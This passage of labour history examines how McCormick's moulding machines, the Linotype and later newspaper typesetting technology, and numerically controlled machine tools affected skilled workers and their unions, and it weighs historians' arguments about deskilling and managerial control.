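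The $500,000 figure is much less reliable than Toharia's own figure of $70,000. Toharia traced the $500,000 to a manuscript history of the factory by R. O. Johnson, whereas his own figure comes from the treasurer's monthly reports to the board, which recorded the money as the company spent it. The treasurer may have listed some related costs, such as work on the building, under other headings, but they would have had to be enormous to explain the difference.

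Whether the machines cost $70,000 or $500,000 matters to Winner's argument. At $18 a week each, the 84 moulders cost the company about $1,500 a week. Replacing every moulder with a labourer at $1.25 a day would have saved nearly $900 a week. At that rate, the company would have recovered $70,000, the treasurer's figure, in about a year and a half of full working, while recovering $500,000 would have taken almost eleven years. At the treasurer's figure, a manager who expected the machines to work could have bought them just to save on wages. Because the price alone does not prove a union-breaking motive, the case for one has to rest on the letters and on what McCormick did afterwards.

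Accounts conflict on how well the machines worked. Michael Schaack, the police captain who investigated the Haymarket bombing, wrote that ordinary labourers turned out far more moulds with them once they had learned how. But his account, excerpted by Anarchy Archives, is hostile to the strikers, and he had no particular knowledge of foundries. Toharia agrees with Ozanne that the machines performed poorly. The machines also did only part of the job. The trade paper *Machine Moulding Without Stripping Plates* divides moulding machines into those that ram the sand, those that draw the pattern, and those that do both. McCormick's only rammed the sand, so workers still had to draw the patterns and finish the moulds.

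The claim that the castings cost more is harder to check. Output per worker fell sharply in 1886 and the labour cost of each reaper rose, but the company also spent part of that year locking out its workforce and training replacements. The figures don't show how much of the added cost came from bad machines and how much from the dispute.

McCormick's remained interested in machine moulding after it abandoned the pneumatic machines. In 1891 Pridmore filed a patent application, *Machine for Making Sand Molds for Castings*, that described a new machine, and he assigned it to the company. The three years that Ozanne gives are therefore only how long one unsuccessful model lasted, and the company's interest in the technology continued after its fight with the union ended.

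### How much the machines contributed

Toharia accepts and even strengthens Ozanne's view of the motive, but he disputes how much the machines mattered. He distinguishes the working time an employer buys from the work it gets. If P is the capacity for work that the employer has paid for and L is the work done, then L = e × P, where e measures how well the employer turns P into L. Some changes raise output from the same amount of work, as when an office replaces manual typewriters with electric ones. Others raise e or protect it from strikes. Toharia calls these changes "extractive" and thinks employers will accept some loss of efficiency to make them.

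He concludes that the company bought the moulding machines entirely for this second reason, because it never asked whether they would make casting cheaper. That goes a little too far, since the March letter did ask the price of the machines, and managers may have discussed running costs without writing anything down. But his main point holds up well. The lasting change was that the company, rather than the union, now decided how many helpers a moulder had and who could work in the foundry. The helpers could have taken over much of the work without any machines.

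Comparing the two disputes also suggests that the machines had a limited role. In April 1885 McCormick had strikebreakers and private guards, and he lost. In the spring of 1886 he had the machines as well, but he also had city police escorting his workers, fewer union men in the foundry, and enough people willing to cross the picket line to reopen the factory in two weeks. After 4 May he was also helped by the Haymarket panic, which benefited employers all over Chicago, whether or not they had bought new machinery.

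The machines could still have helped McCormick. If they let a few non-union moulders and some labourers produce even mediocre castings, they improved his fallback, which in the bargaining example is enough to make an inferior machine profitable. They may also have given him the confidence to provoke a dispute he might otherwise have avoided. Toharia doesn't say how many of the 1886 castings came from the machines, so their contribution cannot be measured. The dismissals, the helpers and the police are much better documented, and together they could have defeated the moulders without the machines.

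### The union after 1886

The moulders never got their old position back at McCormick's. With the union gone from the foundry and new machinery arriving in the other shops, output per worker more than tripled between 1886 and 1892. The Encyclopedia of Chicago's *Agricultural Machinery Industry* puts McCormick's wages among the highest of any factory in the city by 1894, when the company had no trouble of its own during the strike at the nearby Pullman railway-car works.

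In 1902 McCormick's merged with its main competitors to form International Harvester. The new company continued to offer higher wages and other concessions when workers became restless, while refusing to recognise unions and removing suspected organisers. Spectre dates the workers' successful effort to build their own union to the 1930s. They had to organise in secret at first, with help from the Communist Party, and their union included the whole workforce instead of a single trade. This was almost fifty years after the pneumatic machines arrived. The machines lasted about three years, so the company's hiring policy better explains most of the delay.

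### Moulders elsewhere

The national union was doing well in the same years. Montgomery's *Labor in the Industrial Era* lists iron moulders among the trades whose unions reached their greatest strength after the mid-1880s. Most of the members made stoves. *The First (recorded) National Labor Negotiations in America* (2016) estimates that there were 12,000 to 15,000 stove moulders in the early 1890s and that most of them belonged to the union, compared with about one in six American moulders overall.

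Stove manufacturers had formed their own defence association in the mid-1880s to fight the union, but in 1891 the association and the union signed the Chicago Agreement, under which they would settle local disputes by negotiation. The agreement suited employers because the union tried to impose similar labour costs on every firm, including those outside the association, so competitors could not undercut them by paying less. In 1893 the union used the agreement to ask for a 15 per cent rise across the industry. Its president, Martin Fox, reminded the manufacturers that many of the poor workmen they complained about had entered the trade as strikebreakers. The union then had to admit them to protect itself. The manufacturers refused the rise because a depression was beginning, but they kept the agreement. Over the next four years the union lost only 11 per cent of its members.

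Stove manufacturers did not have a machine that could do the moulders' work. Stove moulding remained almost entirely a hand trade into the 1900s, and the method changed so little that moulders and manufacturers could keep the same list of piece prices for years. McCormick's experiment in Chicago did not weaken the moulders' hold on the stove foundries.

Hand skill also lasted in Toronto. *Toronto Metal Workers and the Second Industrial Revolution, 1889-1914* (Roberts, 1980) found that skilled men still dominated the city's metal trades in 1914, although managers had spent years trying to speed up their work. Canada Foundry opened one of the most modern plants in the country in 1905, but its 342 moulders still made castings for 20-ton turbines by the old methods. An engineer who toured the plant found several devices that saved common labour but none that replaced skill.

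Massey-Harris, the city's largest factory, is the closest comparison with McCormick's. It also made farm machinery and needed many small iron parts. It tried to save the moulders' time rather than replace them. It put some of their benches on wheels and used overhead tracks to bring molten iron to the moulders, who still poured it themselves from sixty-pound ladles.

Toronto's metalworkers still lost ground to employers. Roberts counted only three strikes that were directly about new technology or management methods, and he blames the defeats on the size of the new corporations. During a strike, the owners of small shops usually broke with other employers and accepted the union's terms because they could not do without skilled men for long. A large corporation could wait, as McCormick's did in 1886 when it gave up a good part of a year's output and profits to take control of its foundry.

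## Newspaper typesetting in the United States, 1886-1975

The stove moulders kept their trade because nobody had a machine that could do it. Newspaper compositors set type by hand, and from 1886 publishers could buy a machine that did it about four times as fast. Yet the compositors' union was stronger after the change than before it. The methods that publishers began using in 1947 to avoid relying on the composing room did the union far more damage. By 1974 its New York branch was giving up control of the work in exchange for guaranteed jobs.

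### Setting type by hand and by machine

A hand compositor took metal letters one at a time from a tray with a compartment for each character and lined them up in a small holder called a composing stick. At the end of each line, the compositor adjusted the spaces between the words until the line filled the column. After printing, someone had to put every letter back in its compartment. The economist Barnett (1926) wrote in *Chapters on Machinery and Labor* that this work had hardly changed in four hundred years. Printers measured output in ems (an em is a square as wide as the type is high), and a compositor averaged no more than 1,000 an hour.

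Ottmar Mergenthaler's Linotype cast new type instead of arranging old type. cultureNOW's *Linotype Machine Invented* dates its first commercial use to July 1886, at the *New York Tribune*. When the operator pressed a key, a small brass mould of that letter slid down from a magazine. Once the line was nearly full, wedges between the words spread it to the width of the column. The machine then forced molten metal against the moulds to cast the whole line as one bar, called a slug, and returned the moulds to the magazine. Printers melted the slugs down afterwards, so nobody had to sort letters.

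Newspapers usually printed from curved metal plates rather than directly from the slugs. According to the printing-history website CircuitousRoot, they made up each page from slugs, pressed a thick sheet of paper against it to take a mould, and cast a plate from the mould to fit a rotary press. Other trades did most of the work after the type was set. Stereotypers cast the plates, photoengravers made plates of the pictures, and pressmen ran the presses. The compositors, whom newspapers called "printers", could hold up production because the stereotypers could do nothing until a page was in type.

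Publishers bought Linotypes mainly to cut typesetting costs. The *Tribune*'s publisher, Whitelaw Reid, was in a long dispute with the city's printers' union, so he may also have hoped the machines would help him against it. But most large newspapers already employed union printers and kept them when the machines arrived.

### How many compositors the Linotype displaced

The machine spread quickly once Mergenthaler's company had improved it. The company built 57 in 1890 and 1,076 in 1895, and about 7,500 were running in the United States and Canada at the start of 1904. Barnett calculated that these could have replaced 36,000 hand compositors. He counted four compositors to a machine, which gives 30,000. He raised this to 45,000 because many offices ran two or three shifts, then lowered it to 36,000 because operators worked about eight hours a day and hand compositors had worked ten.

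Far fewer than four printers lost their jobs for each Linotype. In fifteen New York offices that an official of the printers' union surveyed in 1895, 293 Linotypes came in and the number of printers fell from 1,512 to 968, a loss of fewer than two per machine. The survey gave no later figure for the 396 substitutes who had also worked in these offices, and they may have been the first to go, but the gap between two and four is still large. The offices had put their own compositors on the machines, and these operators were still learning, averaging only 3,445 ems an hour.

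Cheaper typesetting also led newspapers to set more type. They stopped buying ready-made material from outside suppliers, and editors felt freer to throw away stories already in type. After 1897 newspapers competed by printing bigger papers, and Barnett thought the extra work then exceeded the work the machines had saved.

Compositors struggled from 1894 to 1896 because Linotype machines arrived during a depression. Older compositors suffered most. Many had spent their lives setting plain columns of text, the work the Linotype did best, and could not learn the keyboard well enough to keep up. Some moved to small towns that still set type by hand, and others left printing.

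### The union's claim to the machine

The International Typographical Union (ITU) set its policy on the Linotype before most of its members had seen one. In 1888, when fewer than 100 machines were in operation, its convention voted to recognise them and to seek to have union members operate them at the same pay as hand compositors. The following year, the union ruled that only "practical printers" could run typesetting machines in the offices it controlled. It was claiming jurisdiction over machine typesetting, meaning a recognised right for its members to do that work.

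The claim would have had little effect if the union could not supply operators. Its members were reluctant to learn the Linotype at first, and the 1890 convention urged them to do so. Local unions then negotiated "learners' scales", which set lower pay for the first weeks on the machine, so that an employer would lose less by training the compositors it already had. Several large locals bought or rented Linotypes for members to practise on. The union also kept apprentices off the machines until the last weeks or months of their training, to save the jobs for displaced compositors who would otherwise have had to leave the trade.

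A few locals refused to agree to any pay rate for work on the machines. The national union discouraged this, and the locals could not lawfully strike without its approval, so they soon gave up.

The printers' largest gain was shorter hours. The union asked for an eight-hour day on the Linotype, arguing that the work was more tiring than setting type by hand, and publishers put up little resistance. A newspaper needs most of its typesetting done in the last few hours before it goes to press, so publishers already preferred more machines and shorter shifts. By Barnett's estimate, 80 to 90 per cent of union operators worked 48 hours a week or less by 1904. In the ten largest cities, they earned about as much for eight hours as hand compositors had earned for ten in 1891.

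### Skill or union strength

Samuel Gompers, president of the American Federation of Labor, said the printers had escaped replacement because their union was strong. A colleague told a federal commission that without the union, typists would have run the machines. The labour economist John Commons argued in 1906 that a girl could have learned the Linotype in three months, and that the union had kept women out.

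Barnett disagreed. Employers in several cities had tried unskilled operators and given up. Even non-union offices and offices abroad hired printers to run their Linotypes. An operator needed almost everything a hand compositor knew except where each letter lay in the tray, and had to apply it faster. Interest, repairs and floor space cost the owner nearly the same however much the machine produced, so a fast operator was worth a printer's wage. Employers could not save money through Babbage's principle here, because the machine had not separated the skilled part of the job from the rest.

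The behaviour of the non-union offices is the best evidence, since their owners had every reason to hire cheaper people if they could. Barnett also noted that only 5 per cent of machine operators were women in 1904, compared with 15 per cent of all printers and compositors in 1900. This is weaker support, because Commons would have expected it too. The union itself was not sure that skill alone would protect its members. Otherwise, as Barnett pointed out, it would have had no reason to keep apprentices off the machines.

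The union's strength affected who learned the Linotype first and how the gains were shared. Some publishers probably also accepted the union's terms because they feared a boycott, which could hurt a newspaper more than it would hurt most other businesses.

The bottle blowers show how little a union could do when a machine made its members' skill unnecessary. With the Owens bottle machine, introduced around 1905, one worker could eventually make as many bottles as eighteen hand-blowers, and the machine's speed did not depend on who attended it. The blowers also had a strong union, but it did not try to place its members on the machine because employing them there was plainly unprofitable. Between 1905 and 1917 the number of skilled blowers and operators fell from 9,000 to 4,000, although the country was using many more bottles.

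### Chicago, 1947-49

By the 1940s the ITU had more say over the composing room than most unions had over any workplace. In New York, according to Freeman's *Working-Class New York* (2021), foremen belonged to the union, a printer with a steady job could hire his own substitute, and strict rules separated printers' work from that of the other newspaper trades. Many contracts required printers to reset advertisements that had arrived ready to print, and then throw the duplicate type away. The union defended this as the only way to keep all its members in work.

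The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 threatened that position by banning the closed shop, under which an employer could hire only union members. On 24 November that year, about 1,500 printers struck Chicago's six daily newspapers. A contemporary report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive, says they demanded higher wages and made a proposal meant to get round the Act. Hudson (1948), writing for the Trotskyist press, argued that the law was a pretext and that the publishers would have kept the old working rules if the union had dropped its wage claim.

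The papers kept publishing. Temporary workers typed the news on VariTypers, typewriters that could space out a line to fill a column. Staff pasted the typed columns onto a page along with headlines made from printed letters on small tabs of card. The photoengravers then photographed the whole page and etched it into metal, as they normally did with a picture, and the stereotypers and pressmen did the rest. This method didn't need a Linotype or a compositor, but it still needed the other trades, and the strike would have stopped the papers if the engravers or pressmen had joined it.

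The new process was a worse way to make a newspaper. Engraving a full page took well over an hour, so the papers set their deadlines two hours earlier and ran shorter stories with older news. The *Chicago Tribune* inserted late bulletins using an adapted Graphotype, a machine for stamping letters into metal address plates. One bulletin appeared upside down on the November 1948 front page that wrongly announced "Dewey Defeats Truman."

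Time's *After 17 Months* reported in the spring of 1949 that the *Tribune*, which had paid 460 printers about $45,000 a week, was now paying 161 VariType operators $10,000. At most of the papers, higher engraving costs and new equipment had used up the saving. The *Tribune*'s circulation had also fallen from 1,010,000 to about 950,000, while the *Daily News* had reached a record. The publishers could still afford to wait out the strike.

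The printers could also hold out for a while, because the union paid them benefits of up to $60 a week. After 22 months they settled for a raise of $10 a week, which the publishers had offered six months earlier. They had lost $13 million in wages, according to Time. In March 1948 a federal judge had also issued an injunction against the ITU at the request of the official who enforced the Taft-Hartley Act.

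After the strike, the printers went back to their Linotypes. VariTyping was a fallback like the one in the bargaining example, too poor to use permanently but good enough to deny the union a victory. Publishers also saw that it might improve. Time's *Manhattan Project* reported that they had voted to spend $280,000 on research into new printing processes, and that quicker and cheaper engraving might allow a newspaper to be "printed" without printers.

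### Tape, film and computers

Later processes removed the need for the compositor's skill in stages. With the Teletypesetter, a person at a typewriter-style keyboard punched holes in a paper tape that ran a Linotype. The keyboard could be in another city. A news agency could send one signal that produced tape for hundreds of papers, each of which had previously paid its own printers to set the same story.

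A tape operator still had to decide where to end each line and how to divide long words. In the early 1960s computers took over these decisions, so anyone who could type could produce usable tape. The *Los Angeles Times*, which did not employ union printers, was among the first papers to install such a computer.

Phototypesetting then replaced metal type with images of letters, which the machine projected on to film or photographic paper. Staff pasted up the result, as the Chicago papers had done with their typed columns. Printers called this "cold type", as opposed to the "hot metal" of the Linotype. Cheaper plate-making had by then removed most of the delay that hampered the Chicago method.

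Finally, newspapers put terminals in the newsroom. A reporter wrote the story on a screen, an editor corrected it there, and the computer sent the finished text to the typesetting machine. Because the reporter's own typing now produced the type, compositors lost the work of retyping or resetting what others had written.

The change also moved the work outside the union's control. The ITU had jurisdiction over the composing room, where every Linotype had stood, but an agency's tape operator worked for a different employer, and reporters belonged to the Newspaper Guild or to no union. To keep control of typesetting, the printers now had to stop publishers from using text that other people had already typed. They had once offered publishers the best Linotype operators available, but with tape and computers they could offer only permission to use that text.

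### New York, 1962-63

New York's printers could withhold that permission more easily than most. The city's publishers had avoided confronting the ITU's Local 6, known as Big Six, which, according to Freeman, had a virtual veto over automation. In 1962 the publishers asked for more freedom to use tape, starting with the stock-market tables.

The local's president, Bertram Powers, had prepared for a long dispute. He had studied two short newspaper stoppages in the 1950s and concluded that both had failed because the unions could not hold out, according to a history of the local by two of its members, Harry Kelber and Carl Schlesinger (cited in Sherman, 2012, *The Long Goodbye*). Powers built an alliance of ten newspaper unions and added to the strike fund.

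Automation was only one of the issues. Powers also wanted higher pay, a 35-hour week, and a common expiry date for all the unions' contracts, because the Guild's contract ran out first and its settlement set the pattern for the other unions. Sherman reports that Powers asked for a raise of $98 a week. A chronology in the New York Daily News more plausibly gives $98.04 as the publishers' estimate of the cost per man of all 48 contract changes the printers proposed.

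On 8 December 1962 the printers struck four papers, and the other publishers locked out their employees. The dispute lasted 114 days and idled about 17,000 people, although only about 3,200 printers voted on the settlement. When the publishers hinted in January that they might print without Big Six, the city's labour council sent 25,000 people to picket the *New York Times*. ITU members across the country voted by almost three to one to give up 3 per cent of their earnings to support the strike. Most of the papers could also hold out because they had strike insurance. The publishers split first, when Dorothy Schiff reopened the *New York Post* on 4 March.

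The settlement provided a package worth $12.63 a week, slightly shorter hours and the common expiry date. Publishers could use Teletypesetter tape, but they could not lay off printers because of it and had to share the savings with the union. The printers rejected the settlement by 1,621 to 1,557, then accepted it in a second vote.

Four of the city's papers closed within a few years of the strike. The *Daily Mirror* closed in 1963. The *Herald Tribune*, the *Journal-American* and the *World-Telegram & Sun* merged in 1966 into a single paper, which closed in May 1967. The novelist Tom Wolfe, then a *Herald Tribune* reporter, blamed the union for all four closures. The strike certainly hurt the papers. When the *Herald Tribune* returned, it had lost 92,000 in circulation and its annual payroll had risen by more than $1.2 million. But the *Mirror* was losing money before the strike, all four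 papers were losing readers and advertising to television, and more strikes followed in 1965 and 1966. The strike probably hastened closures that some of these papers would have faced anyway.

The veto grew stronger for a time. The *Post* tried to install a typesetting computer, but the union asked for half the wage savings. Schiff refused to pay this "enormous tribute" (quoted in Time's *Newsmen v. Printers*) and got rid of the computer. In 1965 the Guild struck the *Times* to win a similar veto, partly because it feared that the printers would get the jobs on any new machines. The Guild went back to work after 25 days without winning the veto.

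Big Six could stop a machine only at the papers where it had members. Chicago's stonecutters had the same problem when they kept stone-planing machines out of the city's yards in 1899. Stone planed elsewhere still competed with theirs, and much of the trade eventually moved to the quarries. Newspapers cannot move so easily, but typesetting technology could develop without New York's papers adopting it. Papers elsewhere bought cold-type equipment throughout the 1960s, and those sales funded improvements to it. In September 1973 Powers disguised himself as an apprentice to visit a trade show in New York. A salesman told him that the latest photocomposing machine was good enough to make union printers irrelevant.

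### The 1974 agreement

In the spring of 1974, printers at the *Daily News* either struck or were locked out after beginning a slowdown, depending on the account. The paper kept appearing, and Sherman writes that it could print two million copies a day without the printers.

The new equipment was only partly responsible. In recollections published by History Matters, a *Daily News* printer said that the machinery was still limited at that point, that the other unions crossed the printers' picket lines, and that some of their members did the printers' work. In 1963 those unions had stayed out for 114 days. This time the printers were back at work after eighteen days, and Powers later negotiated a better contract with the *News* and the *Times* than he had reason to expect.

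| Publishers received | Printers received |
|---|---|
| An unlimited right to automate | A guaranteed job for life |
| An end to many work rules | An eleven-year contract |
| Freedom to ignore seniority in assigning and retraining printers | Six months' paid "productivity leave" |
| A workforce that shrank as people left | $2,500 for those who agreed to retire |

The guarantee covered 1,785 regular printers and full-time substitutes, 810 of them at the *Times*, according to History of Information's *"The New York Times" and "NY Daily News" Introduce Typesetting Automation*. Members approved the contract by 1,009 votes to 41.

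The publishers had several reasons to pay so much to a union that one of them could already do without. The *Times* had not shown that it could publish through a strike, and it had promised the printers in the 1960s that it would cut their numbers only as people left. The guarantee was also cheaper than it sounds, because most of the printers had been in their forties in 1962. Many were within ten or fifteen years of retirement, and the cost would fall every year as they retired. In return, the publishers could install the whole system at once instead of bargaining over each machine.

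The *Times* set its last hot-metal issue on 2 July 1978, using the last of its 160 Linotypes. The printers who stayed learned to paste up pages, a job that computers later eliminated too. Freeman calls the emptied composing rooms "ghost towns", but he also considers the printers' security a great achievement, because a whole generation kept its income while its trade disappeared. Sherman found that one printer covered by the guarantee was still on the *Times* payroll in 2012.

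The union had given up future members to protect its current ones. With no new printers coming in, Big Six shrank each year, as did other locals around the country. The ITU merged into the much larger Communications Workers of America in 1987. The deal also hurt the remaining newspaper unions, because a strike by most of a paper's staff no longer necessarily stopped publication. Freeman links this to the attacks the *News* and the *Post* made on their unions in the early 1990s.

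### The *Washington Post* pressmen, 1975-76

Newspapers still needed pressmen's skills, because cold type did not replace the work of running the presses. After giving way to its printers in a dispute in 1973, the *Washington Post* sent managers to a training centre in Oklahoma to learn to run the presses and produce a paper during a strike.

Early on 1 October 1975, the *Washington Post*'s pressmen damaged the presses and walked out. The paper missed one day of publication, then had smaller papers outside the city print its pages while it repaired the presses. Managers and other staff were soon running them. The pressmen also lost support among other employees because of the damage. More than 500 journalists refused to back the strike, so the managers still had articles to print.

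The *Post* hired permanent replacements in December, and the last of the unions that had supported the pressmen returned to work in February 1976. The company defeated the pressmen without a new kind of press because it had enough people who could run the old ones, the first of whom it had trained before the strike began.

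## Numerically controlled machine tools and the theory of deskilling, 1945-1984

After the Second World War, American engineers tried two ways of putting a machinist's skill on tape. With record-playback, a machinist made the first part while the machine recorded the movements, then the machine repeated them. With numerical control, a programmer working away from the shop floor wrote out the movements as numbers. Industry adopted numerical control and dropped record-playback.

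The historian David Noble argued that managers preferred numerical control partly because it moved knowledge from unionised machinists to staff under management. He made this case first in *Social Choice in Machine Design* (1979) and then at length in *Forces of Production* (1984, reissued in 2011). His evidence that managers wanted this control is good, but US Air Force funding probably had more influence on which system was adopted.

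### Two ways to automate a machine tool

A machine tool cuts metal to shape. On a lathe the metal spins against a cutter, and on a milling machine the cutter spins. Machinists controlled the order and speed of the cuts, as they had in the nineteenth century. Car makers already had automatic machines that made one part in huge numbers, but most machine shops made small batches of many different parts, so they needed an automatic machine that could switch between jobs. Engineers had learned from wartime work on aiming guns how to move a machine by electrical signals. Getting the instructions for each part on to a tape was the harder problem.

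Two engineers at General Electric (GE), Lowell Holmes and Lawrence Peaslee, demonstrated record-playback in 1947. Their system recorded a machine tool's movements on magnetic tape as a machinist ran it, then reproduced them to within a thousandth of an inch. They expected that a shop could eventually remove the machinist's pauses and mistakes from the tape and play it back faster than the machinist had worked. The novelist Kurt Vonnegut, then a publicist at GE, based *Player Piano* on the project.

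Numerical control began with John Parsons, a Michigan manufacturer of helicopter rotor blades, who won an Air Force contract in 1949 and hired a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to do most of the research. MIT demonstrated a milling machine in 1952. The programmer described the part mathematically, worked out the cutter's path, and broke that path into hundreds or thousands of instructions, which were coded onto punched tape. The programmer had to foresee every movement, then test the tape on the machine and correct the errors.

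The designers of both systems wanted to use fewer skilled machinists. Holmes's boss called record-playback a "multiplier for the few outstanding machinists", because one recording could run many machines while lower-paid workers loaded them. Record-playback therefore threatened machinists' jobs too, although some machinists still had to make the tapes.

### General Electric after the 1946 strike

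Holmes and Peaslee worked in Schenectady, New York, where 15,000 members of the United Electrical Workers had joined a national strike against GE in January 1946. Machinists led the union. The strikers kept everyone out of the plant, including the engineers who were supposed to maintain it, until a group of foremen and young engineers crawled in through a snowy field. In March GE settled for a rise of 18½ cents an hour, or $1.48 for an eight-hour day, compared with the $2 a day the union had asked for. Lemuel Boulware, a GE vice president, reportedly told managers afterwards that the employees had come to believe they were in control, and that this "fantasy" had to end.

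That November, *Fortune* magazine published "Machines Without Men", an article promising machines that would never ask for higher wages. The article inspired Holmes to explore automation. The engineers did the machining for their recordings themselves and did not tell the union about the project. The project's timing is consistent with a response to the strike, but Noble cites no letter or meeting minutes in which GE gives the strike as its reason. He also writes that Holmes and Peaslee were looking for new uses for wartime inventions.

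His best evidence on motive comes from interviews with GE engineers about thirty years later. Earl Troup, who worked on both systems, said that record-playback left the machinist in control of speeds, cuts and output, whereas numerical control gave that control to management, "and why shouldn't we have control over it?" Another engineer, Orrin Livingston, said managers liked being able to write down what they wanted without arguing. A third, John Dutcher, recalled that Bethlehem Steel asked for an automatic grinder because its operators were limiting output to perhaps eight finished rolls a day. Record-playback would not have solved this, because the operators would have set the pace of the recording.

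Noble also relied on a remark by an engineer from a machine-tool company, who wanted a machine that would do what he said, not what he did. In 1979 Noble took this as evidence that the objection to record-playback was about control, not technical faults. In the book he wrote that the engineer may have wanted managers to give the orders, but was also complaining that a recording could never do more than a machinist's hands could.

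### What else counted against record-playback

That second complaint mattered a great deal to the Air Force. New aircraft needed parts with complicated curves, which a machine had to cut by moving along four or five axes at once. Noble agrees that neither manual machining nor record-playback could do this. The GE system also copied any error in the template (the pattern that guided the cutter) and added small errors during recording and playback. Holmes thought the unfinished equipment had frightened buyers. Around 1950 GE moved him to other work, which he said was probably to stop him from spending more money.

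Noble estimated that machinists could still do more than 90 per cent of metalworking. Record-playback might have suited small shops well, but most of them never saw it. GE sold its controls to machine-tool builders rather than to the shops, and the builders had little wish to make their existing designs obsolete. A simpler system from the Gisholt company disappeared after Giddings and Lewis, a major maker of numerically controlled machines, bought Gisholt.

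Manufacturers were slow to buy numerical control either way, and by 1953 only one company, Giddings and Lewis, had put its own money into it. In 1955 the Air Force agreed to pay for more than 100 machines in its contractors' factories, and machine-tool builders then took up the technology. The Air Force spent at least $62 million on numerical control between 1949 and 1959. In Britain, where no comparable customer appeared, companies abandoned all four of the early projects that Hamilton (1997) studied. If managers had wanted control over machinists badly enough, more of them would have paid for numerical control themselves.

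There is little sign that the Air Force cared about the machinists' unions. It wanted complex parts, quick design changes, and programs that one contractor could pass to another in wartime. Thomas Edwards, the first official it assigned to monitor the MIT project, even recommended record-playback in 1951. MIT's machine needed about 15,000 commands a minute and a fast computer to calculate them, and Edwards thought a recording would be much cheaper. Other Air Force officials may have thought differently about labour, but the records that could have shown this were gone by the time Noble began his research.

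### Braverman's theory

Harry Braverman, a coppersmith turned publisher, set out the general theory of deskilling in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). He started from the same distinction as Toharia, between the time an employer buys and the work the employer gets. If the workers know more about the job than the manager does, they can decide how fast to do it. Managers therefore try to learn what the workers know, move the planning to an office, and send back detailed instructions. Braverman called this the separation of conception from execution. He took the idea from Frederick Taylor, an engineer who had managers prescribe machinists' methods to try to stop the machinists from holding back output.

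Braverman added Babbage's principle, that splitting up a skilled job lets an employer pay less for each step. He thought employers had applied both ideas to clerks as well as craftsmen, and he used numerical control as a leading example. He accepted that a machinist could learn to write the programs, but thought employers rarely allowed this because dividing the work let them hire people at lower wages.

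Critics objected that Braverman left workers out of his account. The labour historian Jeremy Brecher pointed out in 1977 that managers design jobs partly in response to what workers do, so a history of work cannot cover only management's plans. Noble agreed with Braverman about what managers wanted but thought he had wrongly assumed that they achieved it.

Others thought the main motive was cost. Even *Technology and Productivity*, in the radical magazine Science for the People, said employers adopted new technology mainly to raise profits by raising productivity. Noble replied in an interview with Multinational Monitor (1984) that direct labour made up only about 10 per cent of the cost of metalworking, yet 80 per cent of engineering effort went into reducing it. But machinists also determined how much an expensive machine produced in a day, so engineers could have had good financial reasons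 to concentrate on them.

### Numerical control on the shop floor

The new machines could not make good parts by themselves. Cutters wore down, castings came in uneven, metal sprang back after the machine released it, and programs contained mistakes. An operator had to notice and correct for these problems. Many companies first put unskilled workers on the machines, then replaced those workers or raised the grade of the job.

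Operators could also still control the pace. The machines had dials for overriding the programmed speed, and Noble often found every dial in a shop set to 70 or 80 per cent. Some managers responded by programming the machines to run at 130 per cent. Others locked the dials, but then operators could not make the adjustments that good parts required. A manager in Connecticut complained that the workers would still have "a thousand ways to beat you" however many computers he had.

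GE learned this at its aircraft-engine plant in Lynn, Massachusetts. It put operators of numerically controlled lathes two pay grades below operators of ordinary lathes, although both often made the same parts. The union replied that the new machines took at least as much skill. In October 1964 the operators walked out after discovering that managers were secretly paying two of them the higher rate. The following January the whole plant struck for 28 days, and GE gave way on the pay grade. During the dispute, a union researcher looked at other factories and found no consistent pay rate for operating the new machines. The rate seemed to depend on how well each local union could bargain.

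### The pilot programme at Lynn, 1968-75

The higher pay did not solve the production problems. The lathes stood idle too often and produced too much scrap, and the operators refused to do more than the job required because managers treated them as button-pushers. In 1968 GE proposed an experiment, the Pilot Program, which started with seven machines and 21 operators. The operators worked without a foreman, corrected programs, inspected their own first parts, did some maintenance and helped organise the work. GE paid them a 10 per cent bonus, which it later raised to 16 per cent for the original group.

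A General Motors executive who visited in June 1972 reported less scrap, better use of the machines and no grievances. A month later GE told the union that it saw no significant fall in labour costs and no improvement in quality or machine use. Both claims are hard to check because nobody had established a proper baseline, and GE measured machine use as the time the lathes spent running under tape control. The union objected that this measure ignored new parts, short production runs and poor scheduling by management.

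Machinists elsewhere in the building wanted to join the programme, and unions at other GE plants were asking about the bonus. Head office objected to the effect on company-wide pay and doubted that it could manage a larger programme. In 1974 GE agreed to continue only if foremen and fixed lunch breaks returned. It ended the programme in 1975 and phased out the bonus over the next four years. Most operators voted to accept those terms, although a small group wanted to fight for the programme and would have given up the bonus to keep the foremen away.

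Noble concluded that GE valued control above profit, and he reports that output and quality fell after the old rules returned. GE's complaint that it could not manage the area supports his conclusion. But one manager estimated that the programme cost $800,000 a year, and extending the bonus to the rest of the building would have cost more. Without reliable production figures, we cannot rule out that GE ended the programme to save money as well as to restore the foremen's authority.

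In 1978 Noble visited a state-owned weapons factory at Kongsberg, Norway, which used the same types of machine as Lynn, with newer controls that let operators edit a program on the spot. GE often locked these controls, and when a program failed at night the machine could stand idle until a programmer came in. At Kongsberg the operators had all learned programming and routinely rewrote the programs to suit themselves. Their strong union had hired its own computer experts and won a say in new technology. Noble also asked two managers in Connecticut why their operators could not do the simpler programming. They gave several technical reasons, and after he had answered each one, one manager admitted that they did not want the operators to do it.

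### What happened to machinists' skills

Keefe (1991), in *Numerically Controlled Machine Tools and Worker Skills*, tested the theory on wage surveys covering 57 machining jobs in American machinery manufacturing. Over thirty years, as numerical control spread, average skill either fell by about 1 per cent or did not change significantly, depending on the measure. This is hard to reconcile with Braverman's prediction of general deskilling, and it also contradicts the optimists who expected the machines to raise skills. However, an average can hide losses for some machinists and gains for others.

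Some of the gains in skill were probably in small shops. B. Kuttner, the president of Computer Tool and Die Systems, objected in the *New York Review of Books* that Noble had studied the aerospace industry, which had fewer than 10 per cent of the installed machines. In his experience, machinists in small shops learned to program and gained skill. Kuttner was in the business, but Noble also thought later computerised controls made it easier for machinists to learn programming. *New Process Technology, Job Design, and Work Organization* used a national survey from 1986-87 to examine why some workplaces gave programming to blue-collar machinists and others did not. Adler (1987), in *Automation and skill*, reviewed research from several countries and found that it increasingly supported the view that automation raises workers' skills rather than reducing them.

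Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith (2022), in *Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing*, found that the industries most exposed to computerised tools between 1970 and 2010 raised their productivity and cut production employment. Union members were shielded from the job losses, whatever managers had hoped for in the 1950s.

### Recording skill and relocating it

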